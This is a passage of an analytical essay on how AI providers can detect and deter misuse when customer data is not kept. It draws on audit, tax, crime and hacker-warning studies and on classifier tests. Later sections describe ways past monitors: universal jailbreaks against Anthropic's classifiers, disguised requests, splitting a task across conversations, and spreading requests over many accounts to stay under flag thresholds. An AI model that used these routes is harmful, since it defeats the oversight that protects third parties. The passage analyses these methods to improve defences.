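False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, less common under the new rules. Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

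The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

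The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would still win business despite the repeat visits. If nobody repeated the readings, a well-paid auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee.

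The reform made audit reports more honest but did not increase the share of factories that submitted them. About 70 per cent of factories under the new rules submitted an audit each year. Under the old rules, 74 per cent did so in the first year and 64 per cent in the second, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in either year.

### What carries over to AI customers

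A customer's security team works for the company it reviews, so it is even closer to that company than a Gujarati auditor was. Because a factory saves money by polluting, the finding applies most directly to customers that gain from misuse, such as a front company or a business that doesn't want to lose paying users. It applies much less to a bank looking for a thief, since the bank loses money to the thief.

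Any lie would also come at a later stage. In Gujarat, the auditor took the reading, so a dishonest auditor could hide the pollution completely. In a customer-held system, the provider's software detects the pattern and the customer explains it. If OpenAI's software reports severe hacking activity and the customer calls it an authorised security test, OpenAI at least knows that the activity needed explaining.

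The repeat visits are the hardest part to copy, because a second reviewer has to read the AI conversation, while a second engineer can sample the same chimney without learning the factory's secrets. Two reviewers may also disagree about whether a request for a network scanner was misuse, and no instrument can settle that question.

Honest reports also reduced pollution only because the regulator acted on them. Between 2008 and 2011, Gujarat's regulator took 4,269 actions against factories in the study, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off their electricity. A front company has no similar reason to fear an accurate alert that only it receives.

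### The case for the customer's own reviewers

Providers also have a conflict of interest when they review customers' use. The customer chooses and pays the provider, just as a factory chose and paid its auditor, and a provider that suspends a large bank loses that bank's business. Moving review from the customer to the provider still leaves it with an interested party, though the provider has many customers and depends less on each of them.

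The customer is also better informed than the provider. A provider reading the bank's conversations might see what looked like an attack on a payment server, while the bank's security team would know it had ordered a test of that server for that night. Anthropic says a human reviewer is still valuable for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, and the customer's reviewer can often do both with a phone call.

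Confidentiality rules also make it hard for some customers to show their legal or drug-safety files to outsiders, while their own staff are already cleared to read them. If the provider insisted on reading this material, some of these customers would keep it away from the strongest models or use a competitor's. For them, the realistic alternative to reviewing their own alerts is per-request screening, in which nobody sees the pattern across requests. Even an imperfect reviewer at the bank should catch more thieves than that screening would.

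### Contract terms for handling alerts

A provider can leave review to the customer and still use the contract to penalize neglect or dishonesty. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the terms this would require. The theory and the Gujarat experiment suggest others, which remain proposals.

| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| Only approved organisations may use the arrangement | Published by OpenAI and Anthropic |
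| The customer is responsible for its users' compliance | Published by OpenAI for zero data retention (ZDR) |
| The provider may suspend access on suspicion | Published by Anthropic |
| The provider may withdraw ZDR from a customer after written notice | Published by OpenAI |
| The customer must answer alerts by a deadline | Proposal |
| Unanswered alerts lead to suspension | Proposal for customer-held alerts; AWS has a similar rule for its own enquiries |
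| The provider sends test alerts | Proposal |
| Outside auditors check how the customer handles alerts | Proposal |

None of the four proposals appears in either company's launch announcement. Some may appear in more detailed customer terms, since OpenAI refers customers to a separate guide for "additional technical and operational requirements".

A deadline matters because misuse continues while an alert waits in the queue. In the earlier example, a thief who pays $500 for a new key and earns $200 a day starts to profit after 2.5 days. If the software takes a day to find the pattern, the bank has a day and a half to respond before then. If the bank takes a week, the thief has eight days of access and makes a profit of $1,100.

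The provider can enforce a deadline without reading anything, because it only needs to know that it sent an alert and received no answer. It could then suspend only the key or end user concerned, not the whole account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which also covers the end users of customers' products, already allows the company to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access when it merely suspects a violation. OpenAI could instead withdraw ZDR, which a bank would take seriously. But it must give written notice first, and that would give a front company time to move its campaign elsewhere.

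Deadlines deter neglect, but a dishonest customer can answer every alert promptly with a lie. Test alerts are a partial remedy. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's 2012 theoretical argument for secretly changing the conditions an agent is supposed to monitor and seeing whether the agent reports it. With the customer's advance consent, a provider could stage misuse through one of the customer's keys and see whether the security team noticed. The provider would know the right answer without reading any of the customer's own text. A customer that dismissed half its alerts without looking would pass five such tests only 3 per cent of the time, but one that dismissed a tenth would pass 59 per cent of the time.

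A front company would easily pass a test that used staged requests. It knows which requests it sent, so it could report the staged ones and explain away its own. Tests work better on a business with paying end users. The provider could subscribe to the business's chat assistant under an ordinary name, ask for scam letters and see whether the business acted. The business couldn't tell the tester from a real subscriber, so it would have to treat both alike.

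Outside auditors could examine real alerts as well as staged ones, but the Gujarat results suggest that the customer shouldn't choose or pay them. The provider could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all customers contribute to, and a second firm could repeat a fifth of the work. An industry body could run the fund, though the conflict of interest would partly return if its members were the companies under review. Auditors would need the same clearances as the customer's staff, which may be impossible for privileged legal files.

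They would also need trustworthy records of how the customer closed each alert. According to Pogorelec, customers set up the audit logging themselves under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A contract could require this log to be as tamper-proof as the one Anthropic keeps on its own reviewers, and to show when the customer opened each alert, what it decided and who made the decision.

A front company can evade most of these terms, so the provider's best chance to stop it may be before granting it access. Both companies already vet applicants, and the sign-up page for Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access. Vetting also favours established companies, which have more to lose if the provider catches them hiding something.

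Those companies also helped design the system. Help Net Security describes the more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers. Anthropic intends to make the safeguards broadly available and is working to support products that other companies sell to eligible customers. This expansion will probably bring in more businesses with smaller security teams and less to lose. Anthropic would have to repeat its checks periodically, since a fraudster who couldn't pass them could buy a company that already had.

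## Field studies of deterrence in tax, crime and computer intrusion

Field studies of taxpayers, criminals and computer intruders mostly find that people offend less when detection becomes more likely, but hardly respond when an already heavy penalty increases. This conflicts with Becker's model, which implies that a heavy penalty can make up for rare detection. The evidence is strongest for tax, because a tax authority can audit people at random and already knows who they are. It is weaker for the offenders who most resemble people who misuse AI services.

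### Audits and threat letters in Denmark

The Danish tax authority learns about most income from someone other than the taxpayer. Employers report wages and banks report interest, while people with their own businesses mostly report their own earnings. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, compared the two kinds of income in an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening either a certain audit or a 50 per cent chance of one.

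The auditors found that people had concealed well under 1 per cent of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40 per cent of the income that no third party reported. A computer compares each tax return with the employer's report, so people who hide wages are almost certain to be caught, however few people the authority audits. Danes who declare their wages in full are therefore not necessarily more honest than other people.

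Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but neither changed how much they declared of the income reported by third parties. The letters saying that an audit was certain had the larger effect. The penalty was the same for everyone, so this difference is close to direct evidence that people respond to the chance of detection.

The letters went only to employees and people on benefits, though, and the self-employed have far more income to hide. Auditors also miss cash payments that leave no trace, so the true rate of evasion is probably higher than 40 per cent. A 50 or 100 per cent chance of an audit is far above what most taxpayers face, or what customers with confidential data would accept from an AI provider.

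### When a threat backfires

An earlier experiment in Minnesota had a less clear-cut result. In 1995 the state's revenue department told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) compared the change in these taxpayers' payments since the previous year with the change in a control group that got no letter.

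People on low and middle incomes paid more tax after receiving the letter. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. It was not statistically significant among people who had no business or farm income and did not pay estimated tax (instalments on income from which no employer withholds tax). So far, these results match those from Denmark.

But high earners who received the letter reported less tax than those who did not. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod 1998), an earlier version of the study, suggested that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. A taxpayer who expects an auditor to raise the reported figure has a reason to report a low one.

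A large company that was told an AI provider would examine its traffic might also prepare for an argument, for example by having its lawyers label more conversations as privileged. This is speculation based on one group in one state in a single year. The letter also announced an examination outright, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the odds of examination had risen from 1 to 2 per cent, a change a provider is more likely to make.

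### How long the effect of an audit lasts

An audit could make people more careful or make them think they are unlikely to be audited again soon. Tax researchers call the second possibility the "bomb-crater" effect, after the belief that a shell won't land in the same hole twice.

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) examined a random audit programme that covered more than 53,000 British tax returns. Audits raised the tax that people reported for five years, but only among those found to have made errors. For every pound that auditors collected directly, this later increase brought in another £1.50 to £1.86, so judging inspections only by what they find would greatly undervalue them.

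The effect of an audit lasted longer for stable kinds of income. Advani and colleagues think this is because an audit gives the tax authority information. Once it knows what someone's pension is worth, a sudden fall in the next return looks odd, whereas a fall in a freelancer's earnings could be real. An AI provider would lose most of this benefit under ordinary ZDR. Even if a customer let the provider review a week of traffic, the provider could not compare it with traffic a year later unless the customer also let it keep a summary.

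Norway's tax administration randomly audited one item on people's returns over several years, correcting errors without imposing penalties. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties* reports that people who had got the item wrong complied better for six years, which the severity of punishment can't explain. However, some of them had presumably made honest mistakes and learned the rule from the correction, while a deliberate misuser of an AI model already knows that fraud is forbidden.

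The effect of an audit also depends on how much it finds. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered. Participants complied more after audits that uncovered more of it, and less after ineffective audits. Laboratory stakes are small, but the result suggests that a failed review could also encourage misuse of AI services. A misuser who knows that the provider reviewed the account and found nothing learns that the disguise works.

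Researchers know less about routine checks by letter. According to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), earlier studies mostly covered random face-to-face audits or letters about isolated issues. An automated email from an AI provider is more like a letter than a visit from an inspector, so its effect may be smaller than the British results suggest.

### Prison sentences and police patrols

Deterrence is harder to measure in crime because prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders locked up. If a state doubles its sentences and burglary falls, the longer sentences may have deterred burglars or kept more of them in prison. Crime can also affect punishment, as when rising crime leads politicians to lengthen sentences. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 restatement of a 2013 review, Nagin dismisses many older studies for failing to separate these effects and picks out five that he finds convincing.

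| Harsher penalty | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short jail terms for not paying court fines | Randomised trial of ways to get people to pay | Large increase in payment |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | People with two such convictions, against people tried for a second but convicted of something lesser | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | Adults against juveniles, and Richmond against similar cities | No apparent effect |
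| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Offending just before and just after the birthday | Very small fall, far from statistically significant |
| Adult courts for young men across the United States | Survey answers before and after the age of majority | Perceived chance of jail for car theft up 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in reported crime |

The Florida study shows how researchers can isolate deterrence. The likely punishment for a crime jumps when an offender turns eighteen, but at that point no one has spent extra time in prison because of the change. Any sudden drop in offending would therefore come from the threat alone. An AI provider would need a similar comparison to learn whether its bans deter people, because a ban also reduces misuse by removing the user's access. It could study users who received a warning but kept their accounts.

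Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, possibly none, while short penalties can deter substantially if they are nearly certain. The Californian law reduced arrests, but its evaluators thought that imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. This suggests that a provider could deter more misuse by introducing a moderate penalty where there was none than by making a heavy penalty extreme. The penalty still has to be somewhat unpleasant, so a ban deters nobody if a new account is free, even when the ban is certain.

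The evidence on police is more encouraging. In the first randomised trial of "hot spots" policing, police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with those with ordinary patrols. Seven of nine evaluations of such schemes found significant reductions, and there was no sign that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets. Crime also fell around the National Mall in Washington when police increased their presence there by about 50 per cent during terrorism alerts.

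These effects are real but modest. Doubling patrols reduced calls by at most 13 per cent. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to legitimate job opportunities, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The effect of police is also not purely deterrence, because more officers may arrest more offenders.

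The findings conflict with Becker's advice, though they would fit his model if offenders liked risk or cared little about the distant years of a sentence. The speed of punishment may matter too. Tyler (2025) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed, since few researchers have measured it and the theory is ambiguous.

### Visible patrols and invisible checks

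Nagin divides police work into two roles. Police act as "sentinels" when their visible presence discourages crime, and as "apprehension agents" when they catch offenders afterwards. Most monitoring of AI services resembles the second role. Nagin considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing, and finds only limited evidence that catching offenders deters others. Faster responses to emergency calls, for example, did not even lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime.

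A program that searches last month's records is an apprehension agent. It avoids one of the detective's problems, since the records identify an account and remain in storage. But a misuser can't see the program working, and after a hundred successful requests may doubt that it exists. A refusal, or a warning that arrives within minutes, is more like meeting a patrol, though a careful misuser can also learn from the warning which wording to avoid.

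The effect of visible police probably also depends on the type of crime. In September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. This is a wartime historical account with no control group, and police may have caught few fraudsters even in normal times. Still, much misuse of AI is fraud or resembles it, so the results for street patrols may overstate how much deterrence a provider can expect.

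### Warnings to computer intruders

Experiments on hackers are closer to the stolen-key case. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to break into. Once inside, an intruder saw either a warning banner or nothing unusual. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

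The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence: an offender carries on but does less, or does it more carefully, to lower the risk. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are presumably worth more to an attacker. Deterrence could well be weaker for the most capable AI models too.

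A shorter visit may not mean less harm, because the intruder may have taken what they wanted faster or moved on to someone else's computer, which the experiments could not detect. Two later studies therefore looked at what intruders typed. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. In *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017), a warning made intruders with limited privileges less likely to explore the system or change file permissions, but it had no effect on those with full administrative control.

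All three studies measured how intruders responded to a threat that the researchers did not carry out, so the effect might have faded if intruders had learned that the threat was empty. Maimon told START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, that the 2014 findings apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. A thief looking for a bank's key may belong to that group.

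### Attack services and social platforms

The market for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, is one of the few markets for computer misuse that researchers can observe as a whole. Customers pay a few tens of dollars a month to have a website or a rival gamer's connection flooded with traffic until it fails. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack measurements with the dates of police operations and court cases.

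Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. When police took down a single booter, attacks fell significantly but soon recovered. Broader disruption had longer-lasting effects. After a popular hacking forum closed its section for booter advertisements, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI-led operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several sites, reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. If attacks would otherwise have continued at a steady rate, a one-third reduction over ten weeks prevented about three and a third weeks' worth.

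From late 2017 to the middle of 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed roughly level during the campaign, while attacks on American ones grew. The campaign was cheap compared with an international police operation, and it probably worked because many of the customers were young amateurs who had not thought of themselves as criminals. But the agency did not assign the advertisements at random, so something else might have held the British figures down. The estimates for arrests and takedowns have the same weakness.

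Trials on social media offer better evidence about amateurs. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) warned randomly chosen Twitter users who had posted hateful language that they could lose their accounts. Each warning mentioned a suspended account that the user followed. Over the next week, the share of these users' tweets containing hateful language fell by about 10 per cent, or by 15 to 20 per cent with the most politely worded warnings. The effect had faded within a month. The warnings came from the researchers and did not change the real odds of suspension, so they worked only by changing what users believed.

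Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above the automated moderation threshold with those just below it. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less afterwards, and this effect lasted longer than the drop in their overall commenting. Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects. This fits the idea that enforcement deters better when people notice it, although deletion was also the harsher measure. The study does not cover people who earn money by breaking the rules, who would find it much harder to stop than people who post hateful comments.

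### Taxpayers with names and misusers without them

Danish and British tax authorities can check an audited person's next return, and the five-year effect depends on this. An AI provider can't follow an operator of many false accounts in the same way. An established customer such as the bank is the closest match to a taxpayer because it has a name, a history and assets, so the tax findings are a fair guide for such customers.

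Favoring certainty of punishment over severity might not work well against anonymous misusers. Nagin suggests that arrest deters partly through informal consequences, such as the reaction of friends and family and the loss of a job, which begin with the arrest and can be far worse than the legal penalty. These threaten a rogue employee at the bank but not someone whom a provider knows only by a stolen key. For that person, a higher chance of detection raises only the expected cost of getting another key.

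Organised groups can also learn faster than individuals. A teenager who sees an advertisement about booters may decide that the thrill isn't worth a police visit, but a team with fifty accounts can change one thing after each ban to find out what gave it away. No field study in tax or crime covers a group that can replace its identity fifty times. The booter market's recovery within months is probably the closest warning of how such groups respond.

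### Is there an equivalent of the wage report?

The Danish results suggest that a provider might be able to deter misuse without reading customers' content if it had records as good as an employer's wage report. Wage reports work so well because they contain the number that the taxpayer should have declared. Under ZDR, the provider keeps some records that the customer can't rewrite, such as the number of requests, their times and network addresses, and the bill, but none of them shows what the customer used the model for. A $4,000 bill could come from rewriting payment software or from writing ransomware.

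Even accurate outside records may only move cheating elsewhere. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied companies in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue did not match information from third parties. The companies corrected their revenue but also raised their declared costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected hardly any more tax. Likewise, a thief could adjust whatever the provider measured and keep making the same requests.

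The comparison can still reveal use of a stolen key if the bank keeps its own count of requests. If the provider's records show 1,400 requests on Thursday but the bank's software logged only 1,200, somebody else sent the other 200. Neither company has to read the requests to find this out, and providers already give customers usage figures that supply one of the two counts. The thief could hide only by staying within the normal counting error or by sending requests through the bank's own systems.

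This check would miss the rogue employee, whose requests appear in both counts. It would be useless against a front company, which could falsify its own count.

Customers that pass on a scrambled identifier for each end user resemble employers more closely, because they report on somebody else. But an employer normally has a reason to report wages in full, since it deducts them from its taxable profit, whereas a customer gains nothing comparable from accurate identifiers. A customer that wanted to protect a paying scammer could give the scammer a new identifier after each suspension, much as an employer and a worker can agree on unreported cash wages.

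Classifier scores are the best candidate for independent evidence among the data that survives zero retention. They cover every request, they concern its content, and the misuser can't edit them afterwards. However, the misuser writes the prompt being scored, which makes it closer to the self-reported income that Danes often understated than to an employer's report, which the employee doesn't write. A score is therefore independent evidence only to the extent that the classifier can detect misuse despite misleading wording.

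## Tests of misuse detectors, and the arithmetic of false alarms

A provider can treat classifier scores as evidence only if high scores usually mean misuse. Because misuse is rare, they often don't, even when the classifier does well in tests.

Take ten million requests, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are misuse. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of misuse flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, that adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,090 flags are right, so the classifier's precision (the share of flagged items that really are misuse) is 0.9 per cent. In general, if a share m of requests are misuse, and the classifier flags a share s of the misuse and a share w of everything else,

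precision = ms / (ms + (1 − m)w).

Catching more misuse hardly improves precision, which would be just under 1 per cent even if s were 100 per cent. Reducing w improves it far more, because almost all requests are legitimate. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one legitimate request in 100,000, it would produce 100 false alarms and 90 correct flags, and precision would be 47 per cent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests a month gets one wrong flag on average. That is a nuisance if the flag only blocks the request, but if every flag led to a suspension, the provider would suspend 63 per cent of such accounts each month.

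Anthropic has made false alarms less disruptive for users who send biology requests to Fable 5. When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a capable model that is weaker in biology, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* calls the blocking a trade-off, which the company accepts because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

### A second check, and a count by account

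A provider can run a slower, more careful classifier on whatever the first one flags. About one in 112 of the flagged requests is misuse, compared with one in 100,000 of all requests, so the second classifier's task is much easier. If it confirms 90 per cent of the real misuse and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms, 81 correct flags and 100 wrong ones remain. Precision rises to 45 per cent, but the share of misuse caught falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

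This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the second also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both react to the word "exploit", about 5,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be 1.6 per cent.

Counting flags by account can help even more. Suppose the ten million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and one misuser sent all 100 bad ones. That account collects about 90 flags, while honest accounts average one. If the provider acts only on accounts with at least ten flags in a month, it finds the misuser almost every time. If wrong flags fell at random, roughly one honest account in ten million would reach ten.

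However, some honest accounts attract more wrong flags than others. If 20 of the honest accounts belong to security firms, and the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of their requests, each gets about 50 flags. The rule then picks out 21 accounts, only one of which belongs to a misuser. That is still far better than 10,090 separate flags, because someone can telephone 21 customers.

The misuser can defeat the rule by spreading the 100 requests over 50 accounts. With two bad requests in each, almost none of those accounts would reach ten flags.

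This counting doesn't require the text, so a provider that keeps classifier results under ZDR, as Anthropic does, can still do it. The main loss from deleting the text is that the provider can no longer check which flags were right.

### When nobody may read the flagged text

A person usually makes the final check. Reading all 10,090 flagged requests at two minutes each would take about 340 hours and would separate the 90 real cases from the rest fairly reliably. If the provider's staff are not allowed to read the text, the provider has to act on the flags without review, pass them to the customer, or raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags fewer requests.

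Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more misuse through. If a stricter setting wrongly flagged only one legitimate request in 100,000 but caught 30 of the 100 bad requests instead of 90, precision would rise to 23 per cent.

A provider that can't read flagged text also can't measure its own precision. Successful appeals reveal some of the wrong flags, but most people won't appeal over a single refused request. If customers won 1,000 appeals against the 10,090 flags, the provider would know only that at least about 10 per cent were wrong, when the true figure was 99 per cent.

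### An image classifier in the laboratory and in live traffic

Images of child abuse are an exception, because OpenAI's staff review flagged images even under ZDR and can check whether the flags were right. On 16 November OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model was built and how well it performs, for a new version of the classifier that flags these images. The card covers tests on labelled images separately from an evaluation on live traffic, and has a section on interpreting precision in the live-traffic evaluation.

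Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61 per cent of the labelled abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. The share it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as large for the first group. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether theirs do better. A single average detection rate would have hidden the gap, and an average for a text classifier could hide a similar gap between languages.

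Those detection rates don't measure how often a flag in live traffic is right. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate by OpenAI, based on images that users had uploaded, that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than the existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right, but how often that is depends on the old tool's rate. If 2 per cent of the old tool's flags were right, about 4 per cent of the new one's would be. If 40 per cent were right, about 77 per cent of the new one's would be.

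Two companies that tried the classifier early reported very different results, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a company may confirm a flag without banning anyone.

Even with identical settings, the same classifier would perform differently at two companies with different rates of abuse. If its precision is 72 per cent where one image in 1,000 is abusive, it drops to about 20 per cent where one in 10,000 is. A bank probably has far less misuse in its traffic than a free public chatbot, so precision measured on the chatbot would overstate the classifier's precision at the bank.

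For *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model), OpenAI wrote challenging prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It cautions that the results don't represent how often such prompts arise in live traffic. Without that frequency, readers can't calculate precision from the share of bad prompts a system stops.

### Tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published tests of its Constitutional Classifiers that are unusually detailed for text classifiers. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38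 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems. They paid people to look for "universal" attacks, single methods that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

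| System | Computing, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the prompt and the answer separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a cheap classifier first | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Same, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

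The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations as it writes, so it takes almost no extra computation. In a month of live traffic, it passed about 5.5 per cent of requests to a second classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05 per cent. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The probe and the second classifier make different mistakes, more so than two ordinary classifiers do, so combining their scores works well. The system judges requests as the model answers them, so a provider could run it under ZDR.

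A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is low enough that few customers would notice, but most of the refusals could still be wrong. If one request in 100,000 were an attempt to misuse the model for such weapons, and the system caught every one, only 2 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

The improvement in security is less certain than the saving in cost. Attackers found so few weaknesses that, if the first and last systems were equally secure, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the last one about 15 per cent of the time. The attackers also did not work equally hard on each system. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

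An attacker who disguises a request to get past the classifier may also get a worse answer. When the researchers applied two such disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. The researchers found the difference between the two worrying, because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce accuracy less.

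Paid attackers differ from real misusers, so tests that rely on them can overstate or understate how well a system would stop real misuse. The paid attackers needed a method that worked on many questions, whereas a misuser may want only one answer. But the final system's only serious weakness took 30 hours to find, and someone who spent 30 hours failing on an ordinary account would probably be flagged many times and lose the account. Real misusers can also wait for a new model, buy a working method or move to another provider. A test that runs for a few weeks on one system can't measure how often they do these things, or how quickly a classifier that worked at launch gets worse.

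The results also concern a kind of misuse that is unusually easy to tell from legitimate use. Few customers have a good reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, while security teams ask for network scanners every day, so classifiers for hacking and fraud probably raise more false alarms to catch the same share of misuse.

### Anthropic's judgement of its own defences

In its May 2025 report on safeguards against these weapons, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to identify a "quantitative or precise target" for how robust the safeguards should be. The company's August 2026 Risk Report still rates risk in words. According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Hacking is not one of the report's four threat models, so it has no rating,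 though ai.rud.is considers it the strongest influence on the document.

The report's phrase "not yet highly robust" describes only Anthropic's defences against deliberate attempts to copy its models by training on their answers, and not the misuse classifiers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026, no blocking classifier for biology screened traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers. Only the contracting firms had vetted these people, who numbered about 50,000. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of their flags, so nobody noticed they were missing.

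Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it had kept transcripts. It used a newer model to classify them, and the model flagged 62 that were not part of authorised security testing. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it would have had no transcripts to search, so retention also lets a provider recover from its own mistakes.

The search is only moderately reassuring. A system that flagged 0.05 per cent of 133 million exchanges would have flagged about 66,500. The later search must have applied a much stricter standard, covered only some of the traffic or examined traffic much more innocent than usual. Anthropic also argues, plausibly, that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained use. But the evidence would then be spread across long series of exchanges, and a classifier that judges each transcript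 separately can miss it.

### How much a monitor gains by seeing more

A monitor can combine weak pieces of evidence into strong evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and some feature of a request, such as naming another company's network, is twice as common among misusers as among honest customers. One such request raises the odds that the account belongs to a misuser only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If 14 requests each supplied independent evidence of this strength, the odds would double 14 times and reach about 1.6 to 1, a 62 per cent chance of misuse.

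In practice the evidence is rarely independent. A firm that tests its clients' defences routinely names other companies' networks in its requests, so the fourteenth such request adds hardly any evidence of misuse beyond the first.

The provider can do this sum from stored scores if the classifier has recorded the right feature each time. Stored text is useful when nobody knew in advance what to score, because the provider can search past traffic for a method it has just learned about.

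Cunningham and colleagues measured the gain from added context within a single exchange. Attackers had got past the older system by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. A classifier that read the prompt and answer together cut the rate of serious weaknesses from about 19 per million attempts to 9. The added context may not explain the whole drop, because the new classifier was also larger than the one that had checked answers before, and it guarded a different model. Only two weaknesses were found in the newer system, so some of the difference may also be luck.

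*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* built tests in which an attacker splits a dangerous task into small, harmless-looking requests across separate conversations. It found this effective for getting help from models that would have refused the whole task, and it recommended defences that keep track of earlier requests. The results are good evidence that screening each request on its own can miss misuse, but weaker evidence about live traffic, where a monitor must find the pieces among many legitimate requests.

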